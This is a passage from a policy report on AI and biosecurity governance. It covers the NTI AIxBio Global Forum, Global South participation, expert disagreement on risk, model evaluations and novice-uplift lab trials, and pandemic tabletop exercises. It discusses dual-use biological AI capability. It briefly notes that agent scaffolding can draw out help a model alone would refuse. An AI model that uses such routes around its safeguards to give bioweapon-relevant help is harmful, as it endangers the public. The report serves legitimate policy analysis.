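The other main limit is on what participants can share. The US participant assumed that someone at every meeting was gathering intelligence, and did not mind, because the point was to get a message across. But this means participants cannot discuss anything secret. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), for example, restricts members of the group, which NTI runs with Concordia AI, to discussing information that is already lawfully public. An expert who knows of an unpublished weakness in a model therefore cannot raise it there.

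Such talks can still be worth holding between rivals. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that runs a similar dialogue with Tsinghua University, attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) adds that the dialogue could explore new issues before either government had fully worked out a position. An expert's suggestion is more likely to end up in official policy at that early stage. Once governments have settled positions, unofficial participants may do little more than repeat them.

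### What members from the Global South have asked for

The Global South is a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. NTI doesn't publish minutes of the Forum's meetings, so the best evidence of what members from these countries want is what they and their organisations have written elsewhere.

Zakariyau Yusuf, a listed Forum member, belongs to the Tech Governance Project, a nonprofit that works on emerging technologies in Africa. *Introducing Tech Governance Project* says the group aims to get Africans into the forums that define "redlines and boundaries", where their participation was "currently lacking". According to the same post, 47 African countries have no AI strategy and 28 have no biosafety laws, and a seat at a forum is of limited use to a government that has no law to amend or nobody to send.

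The second request is therefore for capacity. Suryesh Namdeo, another Forum member, works at the Indian Institute of Science. In *Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier*, Sarawagi and Namdeo (2026) observe that policymakers with few resources tend to treat AI and biology as a problem for the future. They want India to develop its own ability to evaluate models for biological threats, and to encourage DNA companies to adopt global screening standards. The Indian think tank ORF (2025) similarly wants India to test existing tools against local conditions, including the country's security arrangements.

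Sarawagi and Namdeo also write at length about false information during an outbreak, which can lead people to ignore health advice, and about cyberattacks on laboratories and biological databases. The forums' recommendations mostly leave out both subjects. A government with a weak health service might reasonably worry about these before it worries about an AI-designed virus.

The third request is for access. At a meeting in Trieste in February 2024, scientists from all five UN regional groups warned that AI could widen the gap between countries, because using it well takes money and expertise. InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) also records a concern that tighter control of AI tools could limit beneficial uses and international cooperation. CEPI reports that participants at a workshop in Nairobi two years later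 wanted any decision about who counts as a trusted user to respect equitable access.

The forums' texts only partly reflect these requests. DNA screening is the best match, since Indian authors and the INHR group both want it. The INHR group also asks each government to train specialists, but it doesn't ask richer countries to pay for training elsewhere. NTI's July 2025 statement calls for engagement with "a diverse range of stakeholders", but its three accompanying recommendations contain nothing specific on access, capacity or representation.

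NTI has come closer in other work. Before the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Butchello, an NTI programme officer, argued that research funders should pay for the safeguards they require, which would help institutions that cannot afford them. Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium spoke at NTI's Geneva event, so an African member helped present the Forum's main text as well as sign it.

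The technical working group on evaluations, however, draws its members from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. This is understandable, since most of this testing happens there, but it leaves out India, where a Forum member has publicly asked for this skill. Inviting a few observers from countries that want to learn would have little downside, especially as the group uses only public information.

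NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* reports that only 27% of 141 countries in the Global South had a national AI strategy, and that none of those strategies dealt with biosecurity. It urges these countries to use meetings such as the Forum to press for rules in the countries where companies build the models. This is good advice but hard to follow, because the Forum's public membership list includes no government officials from the countries concerned.

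Convenors could also recruit more widely. Maria Espona, the Forum's listed Argentine member, was a rapporteur in Trieste, sits on a World Health Organization advisory group and co-chairs a workshop series for the US National Academies. She is evidently well qualified, but one person cannot represent Latin America at every forum. Others are available, since six of the ten committee members profiled in the National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology*, including Espona, work in Argentina, Mexico or Peru.

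### Whether to seat sceptics

Guest lists don't include opinions, so whether convenors invite people who doubt the risk has to be inferred from other evidence, such as a meeting's programme. The five-hour meeting at Johns Hopkins included half an hour on which risks were most important to prevent. The three group discussions were about rules, further safeguards and accountability. No session was about whether AI models made biological attacks much more likely, even though the host's report described the size of the effect as "still unclear".

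NTI's record is similar, although Carter and colleagues had acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. Only people who accepted the July 2025 statement's account of the danger could sign it, and all three speakers listed for the Geneva event had done so. Some Forum members may have private doubts, but the public programme gave them no obvious place to raise them.

The Trieste meeting, by contrast, had 38 participants from 32 countries, and their report mentions "much hype" about both risks and benefits. Some participants pointed to the physical barriers to making a weapon and said that attention to AI might distract from more likely threats. Others thought AI could be a game-changer. The report offered no recommendations, which probably made it easier to include both views.

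Organisers have decent reasons to leave sceptics out. A group with one day to design a screening rule cannot spend the morning debating whether the rule is needed. Persuading a doubter may require details that should not be shared widely. And a government can sensibly prepare for a disaster that most experts consider unlikely, so participants don't always need to agree on the odds.

But excluding sceptics does more harm when a forum makes claims about the risk. If everyone who signs a warning already believed it, a minister can learn little from the signatures about how the claim would hold up under criticism. Sceptics can also notice when a safeguard would burden ordinary research for little benefit. Johns Hopkins itself wanted governments to keep reassessing the threat so that regulation would not needlessly slow useful work, and sceptics are well placed to help with that.

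Sceptics may also agree to more than convenors expect, since a person can accept specific safeguards without believing that a chatbot will soon help start a pandemic. The Decoder reports that 131 people signed an open letter on AI and protein design, including Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of warnings about AI catastrophe. The signatories promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that carry out standard safety checks and to keep evaluating their software for risks.

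A convenor should invite informed sceptics to sessions that judge the size of the risk, and publish their disagreements alongside the result. It needs them less in a small technical group fixing a known weakness in screening. NTI could do this fairly easily because it already separates the Forum's full sessions from its working groups.

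## Agreeing on how large the risk is

NTI lists a "shared understanding" of the biosecurity risks from AI as the first objective of its AIxBio Global Forum. Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. They were asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

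A forum can try to narrow that range by collecting expert opinion, scoring particular AI tools or looking at experiments. These methods give different kinds of answer, and people who mix them up can end up arguing about different questions.

### NTI's horizon scans

Every six months, NTI publishes a horizon scan of AI and biology, a survey of developments that may matter within about three years. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, each edition draws on published research, model evaluations, companies' technical reports and the views of roughly 10 to 20 experts. NTI invites both earlier participants and new ones. One of the Forum's working groups then comments on the draft and points out gaps.

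*AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, the first edition, came out in March 2026. Teran consulted 21 experts for it in late 2025. It reported that general-purpose AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperformed expert virologists on written questions in the virologists' own specialities. Several leading companies had concluded that their models, without safeguards, might help a novice create a biological weapon.

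Boltz-1, an open biological AI tool, roughly matched Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 within six months, using a quarter of the computing power. Restricting a leading tool may therefore not delay competitors for long. Data was the main limit on progress. Biological datasets are often messy, and they contain the least information on the rare cases that matter most for both breakthroughs and misuse.

Teran expected AI agents to become much better at using biological tools within 18 months. She thought AI would probably run biological workflows at least as well as human experts within two to five years.

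Teran also recorded where the experts disagreed. Some considered AI models of genomes revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. Some thought that better algorithms could make discoveries from existing data, but others thought the data were too poor. They also disagreed about whether companies would keep up voluntary safeguards. This is more informative than a consensus statement, but she did not report how many people held each view or ask them for probabilities.

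The second edition, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), covered developments up to the beginning of April and described steady, incremental progress. A new protein design tool, RFdiffusion3, was about ten times faster than its predecessor. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had used GPT-5 to design and carry out 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. But experts said that such laboratories were mostly limited to fixed workflows, and large biological models still could not reliably predict how mutations would affect a virus.

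Within a month of the scan's cut-off date, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models, and NTI added a section on "step-changes" in capability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved 30% of the bioinformatics problems that a panel of experts could not. NTI thought the model's most striking advance was in cybersecurity, but warned that a similar jump in biology could follow. Because such changes can come soon after a cut-off date, a scan every six months is useful for following trends but can miss the change that matters most to a government.

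### The Global Risk Index

Developers and funders cannot tell from interviews which tools deserve attention. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe addressed this in September 2025 with the Global Risk Index, which assessed 57 leading biological AI tools for dangerous capabilities and dual-use potential (usefulness for harm as well as good).

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools (23%) "Red", or of high concern. Several of these could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Another 15 (26%) were rated "Amber", meaning they need a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The remaining 29 were in neither group.

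These percentages apply only to leading tools, so it doesn't follow that a quarter of the more than 1,000 existing biological tools are dangerous. A Red rating also doesn't show that a malicious user could turn the tool's output into a working pathogen. The index is better for deciding which tools to examine first than for estimating the chance of an attack.

It also goes out of date, as RAND acknowledges. RAND is developing an observatory that will assess new tools continuously. The observatory will publish summaries and share detailed assessments with trusted governments. A calculator will let developers estimate the risk of their own tools, although RAND does not intend the result as a safety certificate.

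### Why test results are hard to compare

Capability evaluations should be more objective than interviews, but two competent teams can test the same model and get results that appear to contradict each other. Because of this, NTI and Concordia AI launched a working group in summer 2026, with technical input from SecureBio. NTI distinguishes four things that an evaluation might test.

| What evaluators test | Question | What the result leaves open |
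|---|---|---|
| A model | How well does the underlying model perform set tasks? | Whether it would do better with other software, and whether a person could use its answers |
| A configured system | How well does the model perform with particular instructions, settings, tools and safeguards? | How well it would perform in another configuration |
| Safeguards | Do the controls prevent or limit harmful help? | What the model could do if someone removed the controls |
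| Human uplift | How much better do people perform with AI than with other resources, such as web search? | Whether other people, tasks or models would give the same result |

Small differences in configuration, such as setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" rather than "max", can change its score, and evaluators do not always report which setting they used. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how adding software that lets a model plan and use other tools can raise its capability, and can even produce help that the model alone would have refused to give.

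A poor score is also hard to interpret. The model may lack the capability, or the evaluators may have failed to elicit it. If the model refused to answer, the score reflects its safeguards more than its knowledge.

Even a sound result has to be connected to a plausible route to harm. A model's higher score on a knowledge test may reflect little added risk if the attacker mainly lacks materials or laboratory skill. Evidence that a model can help fix failed experiments is more worrying, because this help could get someone past a step that would otherwise stop them.

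Besides its reporting standard, the working group plans a classification of evaluations, a research agenda and an exercise in which participants decide how to respond to the same finding. The organisers will then look at whether participants disagreed about the evidence, the likely attacker or the amount of risk they would accept. More testing can settle a disagreement about evidence, but not one about how much risk to accept.

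Members can discuss only public information, so they may lack the exact prompts or system details needed to explain why two results differ. They may often have to conclude that the results are not comparable, which would still be useful to a government that was about to compare them.

### What experiments with people have found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups: 77 used leading AI models and the web, and 76 used the web alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked through separate tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The AI models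 ran without their usual safety filters.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five in the web group (6.6%). This does not show that AI was useless, because so few people succeeded that the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about three-quarters in the success rate to an increase of 2.6 times. The researchers calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

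Other results were weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% of participants completed the task of growing human cells, compared with 55% in the web group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

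The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching.

In an article on the spring scan, Teran wrote that AI does not yet "significantly help" novices with hands-on laboratory work. This is accurate in the statistical sense of "significantly", but a minister could easily think the researchers had shown that AI helps only a little.

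Novices improved much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight tests related to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so this comparison may favor the novices. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that people had not yet learned to use them well.

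Both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference in their results probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. A person can copy a correct answer from a screen but has to carry out a laboratory procedure by hand.

Other studies are smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory with staff who had never worked in a biology laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the pilot had ten participants and showed a trend in favour of AI, but was too small for a firm conclusion. It also lists a 2025 laboratory study by Anthropic, which had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift, and a 2025 trial in which uplift was 2.53 times with Claude Opus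 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

Companies still rely on small studies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, using either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and included a large outlier, yet concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because every participant used an AI model, so there was no measure of how well people would have done without one.

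The companies' own assessments give more cause for concern about people with some training. According to NTI, Anthropic and OpenAI placed Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at equivalent levels of risk in April 2026. Both models could meaningfully help users with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help in developing a new catastrophic weapon.

### How the results changed people's minds

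Before Hong and colleagues released their results, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

| | Web only | Web and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of the whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts. The groups were small, so this may partly be chance. Still, it is a reason for a forum not to rely entirely on specialists for estimates.

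Three months later, 65 of the forecasters took a second survey after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. The organisers had also shown the forecasters one another's forecasts, which may explain some of this agreement.

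Survey respondents also said what would change their minds. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded in a repeat of the trial, compared with 5% of those without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. Disagreeing over estimates like this is more useful than arguing over whether the risk is "serious". NTI could add similar questions to its horizon scans with little effort and compare the answers across editions.

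### What the AI-designed viruses add

In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI to design new viruses. They started with a well-studied virus that infects bacteria and used a genome model called Evo to generate 302 versions, of which 16 worked. The winter scan had already covered the work, which The New York Times (2026) described as the first time scientists had created new kinds of virus with AI.

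The viruses cannot infect people, and they were more than 90% similar to known ones, as Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* noted. But a Chinese newspaper article, 张 (2026), *AI首次从零生成功能性病毒，此类技术带来的生物安全问题不容忽视*, explains that some of them could overcome the defences of two strains of bacteria that resisted the original virus.

The study provides almost no evidence about what novices could do, since a skilled team had to adapt the model, filter its designs and test them in a laboratory. It is more relevant to how much damage a capable group could eventually do. In a commentary quoted by Common Dreams, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI had arrived before the governance to steer it safely.

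### The case for doubt

The main argument for scepticism predates chatbots. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argued that even well-funded state programmes struggled because making a weapon depends on good organisation and on hands-on skill that people learn by working together, neither of which written instructions can supply.

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the early research on AI and biological risk in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and found much of it speculative or limited in its methods. They concluded that the models and biological tools then available did not pose an immediate risk.

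The large 2025 trial gives sceptics better evidence. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Even so, only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, join the steps and avoid being caught. After seeing the results, the forecasters did not expect rapid change. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

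### The replies

One reply is that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than it seems. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find cell culture hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices who had only the web succeeded at it. If specialists misjudged that step, they may also have overestimated or underestimated the difficulty of others.

A second reply is that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and would need less help to become dangerous. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers noted that the trial tested only whether AI could help novices with laboratory work. The laboratory trials described here all used novices, so the sceptics' best evidence is about the people who would need the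 most help. Trials with expert teams would be much harder to run.

Companies also released four leading models during the trial, and all the models it used were more than a year old by December 2026. The spring scan predicted that automated laboratories that design, test and learn in a continuous loop might remove the need for laboratory skill within two to five years. But experts told NTI that current automated laboratories are inflexible, so governments should watch for this change without assuming it has happened.

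Finally, a small probability can justify considerable effort. A 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected loss of $2 billion. That estimate covers accidents as well as attacks, and AI accounts for only part of it, but the large laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about a thousandth of that expected loss. Guerra argues for building layered defences before AI-enabled weapons are "demonstrably effective", because by then it may be too late to prevent the first attack.

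The sceptics seem right that a chatbot in 2025 could not turn most novices into capable virologists. They have much less evidence about trained people using current models, which is a better reason to run more trials than to dismiss the risk.

### Deciding in advance what would change policy

People who disagree about today's risk can still agree on what would worry them. The National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) recommended "if-then" rules that tie new restrictions to observed capabilities, like those RAND reported from the Paris meeting. A sceptic can accept such a rule because they don't expect the condition to be met soon, and someone more worried can accept it because it commits governments to act if the condition is met.

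The condition for government action has to be precise. The Academies found that the biological AI tools of the time could not design a new virus from scratch. Within a year, Teran reported the Evo viruses. Governments would have had to act if the agreed condition had been "AI designs a working virus", but not if it had been "AI designs a virus that can infect people". A forum that includes both virologists and sceptics is a good place to settle such wording before anyone knows which side a new result will favour.

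Experts told NTI for the spring scan that the field had focused on producing test results without first deciding how much risk was acceptable. The 2025 trial at least provides a baseline. The METR commentary suggests that the policy implications would be easier to judge if a future trial found an increase of, say, 15 percentage points in novices' success.

The trial took four people more than a year to organise and run, but a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The commentary therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, possibly with pooled money from AI companies, to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are reliable.

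Waiting for a trial is acceptable only if a company can tighten safeguards afterwards, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model. Safeguards also take months to develop, so the commentary recommends building and testing them before a trial shows they are needed. A company can then act as soon as the agreed warning sign appears.

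## Running a pandemic tabletop exercise for senior officials

In a tabletop exercise, officials, or people playing them, sit together and decide how to respond to an invented crisis as it unfolds. This can help establish who has to act on an agreed warning sign, which is of little use if nobody knows. Convenors also use exercises to persuade senior people that a danger deserves their attention. These two aims conflict because a demonstration works best when the organisers know the outcome in advance, which would defeat the purpose of a test.

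### How to build an exercise

The organisers have to decide which of these aims matters more. In Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, Eric Toner, a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has run some of the best-known pandemic exercises, called the centre's exercises "primarily educational tools". He wanted leaders to see that a severe pandemic can disrupt a country as much as a national security crisis. That kind of exercise can end in disaster whatever the players do. But if a government wants to test a plan, the players need a real chance of success, or it will learn nothing about the plan from their failure.

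Players can appear as themselves or take roles. In the three exercises described in FP Analytics' *Battling Biothreats* (2023), they worked in pairs and took roles unlike their own jobs, so they had to argue from an unfamiliar position. RAND's "Day After" exercises have a more formal setting. Players act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as national security adviser. They discuss options from their fictional staff, then advise the president. Role-play is useful when real ministers can't spare the time, but an expert playing a minister shows only what the expert would do in that job.

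The organisers then divide the story into stages, usually called moves, and give the players updates known as injects. *The PANDEM-2 Simulation Exercise* describes a two-day European exercise whose planners wrote a script about a new strain of influenza and turned it into a list of injects. That was a functional exercise, in which staff of the German and Dutch public health institutes practised their response with new software. A tabletop exercise involves only discussion, so it is easier to arrange but cannot test the equipment.

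The order in which players learn things greatly affects what they focus on. In the exercise described in FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024), players first faced an outbreak of uncertain origin and mostly worried about vaccines, protective equipment and public trust. Seven months later in the story, they learned that a terrorist group had made the virus, and they turned to security. If the organisers had revealed the attack at the start, the players might have spent much less time on the shortages.

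Each move should force players to make a decision that somebody would have to make in a real pandemic, such as whether to close a border or ask a company to withdraw an AI model. If players only discuss the situation, they can agree that it is serious without finding out who is in charge.

Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report on what the players decided, what went wrong and what should change. Players do not always approve the report, but participants in the Trieste rehearsal of a scientific advisory body for the BWC informally endorsed it, according to InterAcademy Partnership (2024). Their endorsement gives readers some assurance that the report matches what happened.

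### Earlier exercises and the arrival of AI

Johns Hopkins held the Clade X exercise in Washington on 15 May 2018. Ten prominent people played US leaders for a day as a new pathogen spread, and the scenario ended in catastrophe, according to PreventionWeb's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, repeated the exercise in January 2019. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019) lists three members of Congress and two senior administration officials among the players.

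Event 201, held in New York on 18 October 2019, added business leaders and used a fictional coronavirus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security then ran Catastrophic Contagion in Brussels on 23 October 2022 with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Gates Foundation, according to its *Tabletop Exercises*.

NTI began running tabletop exercises with the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and military leaders, in 2019. The 2021 scenario featured an engineered monkeypox virus. The fourth exercise took place online on 17 February 2022, with 19 players according to NTI's announcement but 22 according to its report. The fifth took place three years later. NTI's account of its events at the 2026 conference includes a roundtable on the BWC but no exercise.

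AI appears to have first featured in the plot of a published exercise of this kind in February 2024. A year earlier, FP Analytics had discussed AI as background, but its fictional attackers bought synthetic biology technology. In the 2024 story, terrorists used AI to design and produce a virus, and an international consortium used it to develop a vaccine quickly. Social media campaigns then threatened confidence in the vaccine by claiming that AI was dangerous and could not be trusted. FP Analytics warned separately that AI could itself be a source of disinformation, but did not include this in the plot.

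In most later exercises, AI still helped make the virus, though the release was not always deliberate. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

### NTI's Munich exercise of February 2025

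NTI held the best-documented AI exercise as an official side event of the Munich conference, having announced it for 13 February (NTI, 2025). *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025), the report on the exercise, names all 14 players and includes the epidemic model behind the scenario.

Only one of the 14 participants was a serving official, the director of a German military institute of microbiology. The others included former US officials, think-tank experts, two people from Chinese organisations and two from the DNA maker Twist Bioscience. Nobody came from a leading AI company.

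The story had three moves:

- Move 1, 15 July 2026. An engineered virus breaks out in the fictional country of Ankovia and reaches 12 others. There are almost 55,000 cases and 821 deaths, and no vaccine. The players discussed what biological AI tools are, how someone might have used them and why there were so few safeguards.
- Move 2, 12 August 2026. Deaths approach 10,000 and the WHO declares a pandemic emergency. Investigators identify an apocalyptic group that includes trained scientists and had posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy supplies. They confirm that it used biological AI tools. AI is also speeding up work on a vaccine. The players discussed how AI changes the threat from governments and from terrorists.
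- Move 3, 14 August 2027. A vaccine is finally reaching people, after about 857 million cases and 60 million deaths. The players become members of an international commission of inquiry and have to recommend how to prevent another attack.

The players disagreed on some points during Move 2. One thought that AI might help terrorists more with attack and governments more with defence. Another argued that governments need AI less because they already have the expertise to make biological weapons. Several said that attackers would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

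The exercise was closer to a policy workshop that opened with a vivid scenario than to a test of crisis management. The players had little to decide until Move 3, and even then they were choosing future policy. They never had to ration ventilators, restrict travel or decide who could order a company to shut down an AI tool.

In Move 3, the organisers offered six ways to prevent misuse of biological AI tools. The players judged each by its likely effect, its feasibility and its burden on useful science, then said whether to adopt it, reject it or study it further.

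| Option | The players' view |
|---|---|
| Managed access to powerful tools | The most promising option: moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to hold back science if done well. |
| Incentives, such as conditions on research grants | Supported, especially at national level. |
| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high effectiveness but only medium feasibility. One player said that current screening tools "aren't very good". |
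| Codes of conduct and other norms | Easy to introduce, but several players feared that they would be "security theater". |
| Punishments, such as prosecution or sanctions | Sharply divided. Some thought that only national governments could enforce them. |
| Controls on training data | The least popular option. Most players wanted to reject it or explore it only in very limited contexts. |

The verdict on training data is less informative than it looks because the players mostly rejected a broader policy than the one proposed. NTI had defined the option as controls on data that were not yet public or did not yet exist. The players mainly objected that huge amounts of biological data were already public, and Severance and colleagues acknowledge that there was little discussion of private or future data. A facilitator could have pointed out the mismatch and asked the players to vote again.

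None of the players favoured waiting to see how the risk developed. They wanted an international forum to assess threats and discuss which AI capabilities should trigger action, but showed little interest in new treaties or agencies. They also suggested monitoring supply chains and financial transactions for signs that someone was preparing an attack, and learning from banking and cybersecurity, where rules can change faster.

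NTI published the report about ten months later, with four recommendations:

- Governments, industry and philanthropists should fund research on safeguards for AI in biology.
- Governments should set up AI safety and security institutes that cover biology and can test safeguards proposed by industry.
- International partners should develop and share best practices through a global platform.
- Scientists and security agencies should use AI to detect outbreaks, develop vaccines and find people trying to make weapons.

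Severance and colleagues state that these recommendations are their own and do not necessarily reflect the players' views. They were right to say so, because the recommendations only loosely match the discussion. One is entirely about national AI safety institutes, which do not appear in the report's account of the discussion. The call for a global platform does follow from the discussion, but it also suggests more support for NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum. Two of the players, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, signed the Forum's public statement that July.

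### What an exercise can show

Exercises are good at exposing problems of authority and communication. In the 2024 exercise, the team playing the UN disarmament office triggered the Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating biological attacks, but noted that it would be hard to trace the virus to those responsible because its makers had obtained materials and developed it in more than one country. The team playing Africa's disease control agency noted that it lacked respirators. In one of the 2023 exercises, some teams kept blaming Russia for a terrorist attack after the moderator had given everyone reliable evidence that Russia was not responsible. Officials could learn from this that good intelligence may not settle disputes over who carried out an attack.

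Tabletop exercises can show which disagreements affect decisions. Shenk and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended on a few judgments, including whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether it is better to restrict AI models or pursue particular attackers. A government can debate these questions before a crisis. The players also ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build, which would help in a natural pandemic as well.

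NTI's Munich report covers a single run with 14 people, and one run is not much evidence. FP Analytics used the same scenario three times in 2023 with different players. The team playing Belarus turned away from Russia and towards the West only in the second run, and the team playing NATO called for invoking the alliance's collective defence clause only in the third. Someone who saw only one of those two runs could have drawn a confident lesson from something that did not happen in the others.

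Repeating an exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, describes their purpose as preparedness rather than prediction. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte developed the model behind the figure of 60 million deaths in the Munich scenario. Some of its inputs, such as how fast the virus spreads, came from real outbreaks, but the organisers chose others, including that 10% of infections would be severe and that vaccination would start on day 400. If they had chosen 1% for severe infections, the death toll would have been about a tenth as high, or lower still because a larger share of severe patients could have had ventilators.

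The first finding of the Munich report is that the scenario is "plausible". The players included specialists, so their opinion is some evidence for this. But they gave it after playing through the scenario, and the report gives no probability estimates from them. A survey before and after the exercise would have been more useful.

Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue more broadly in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons now distract US policymakers from existing chemical and biological threats, such as Russia's use of a choking agent in Ukraine. In their view, speculative scenarios have filled the gap left as the government closed the committees and conferences where technical experts advised policymakers. They are criticising the policy debate in general rather than tabletop exercises, and data on past attacks can reveal only so much about a new technology. But a dramatic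 film about 60 million deaths competes with duller work on current threats for senior officials' limited time.

The organisers also write the scenario and the lessons, often with a sponsor's support. Emergent BioSolutions, which sells vaccines and treatments for biological threats, supported the 2023 exercises, and the resulting report urged governments to spend more on biodefence and refill their medical stockpiles. CEPI, which supported the 2024 exercise, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat. The players considered a 100-day timetable, and the report called AI necessary for achieving it. CEPI's own account of its trip, by Hebbeler, is titled *Bringing the 100 Days Mission to the Munich Security Conference*. The advice may well be right, and FP Analytics says it kept control of the research and findings in 2024. Still, if players in either exercise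 had concluded that the sponsor's favoured policy was a poor use of money, that result would have been more surprising and better evidence.

### Event 201 and the conspiracy theories

About 65 million people die in the Event 201 scenario. By late January 2020, as a real coronavirus spread in China, a viral claim held that health experts had predicted 65 million deaths, as Snopes' *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* recounts. Some people also suggested that the organisers had known about the virus in advance.

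The timing was awkward for Johns Hopkins, which had published the exercise's recommendations on 17 January 2020 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020). A week later, the centre replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had invented a coronavirus pandemic to show where the response might fail, and had said at the time that this was not a prediction. It added that the figures in its model did not resemble those of the new virus.

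Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) gave the more persuasive answer. Organisers had run similar exercises before, and no similar outbreak had followed. A coronavirus was also an obvious choice, since two others, SARS and MERS, had already caused serious outbreaks. If convenors hold an exercise every year or so and choose realistic threats, one of the scenarios will eventually resemble a real outbreak. This happened again in 2022, when mpox spread internationally and conspiracy theorists seized on NTI's monkeypox scenario from the year before.

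Johns Hopkins has kept running exercises but now labels them more clearly. The participant list for Catastrophic Contagion opens with a notice from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that the scenario and the model's inputs are fictional and that the exercise is a training resource. This is sensible, but it does not help if someone shares a video without the page around it. Organisers who make fictional news reports, as NTI did for Munich, should label them as fictional on screen throughout. They should also publish the model's assumptions so that outsiders can see how the story differs from a real outbreak.

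### Telling a useful exercise from a staged one

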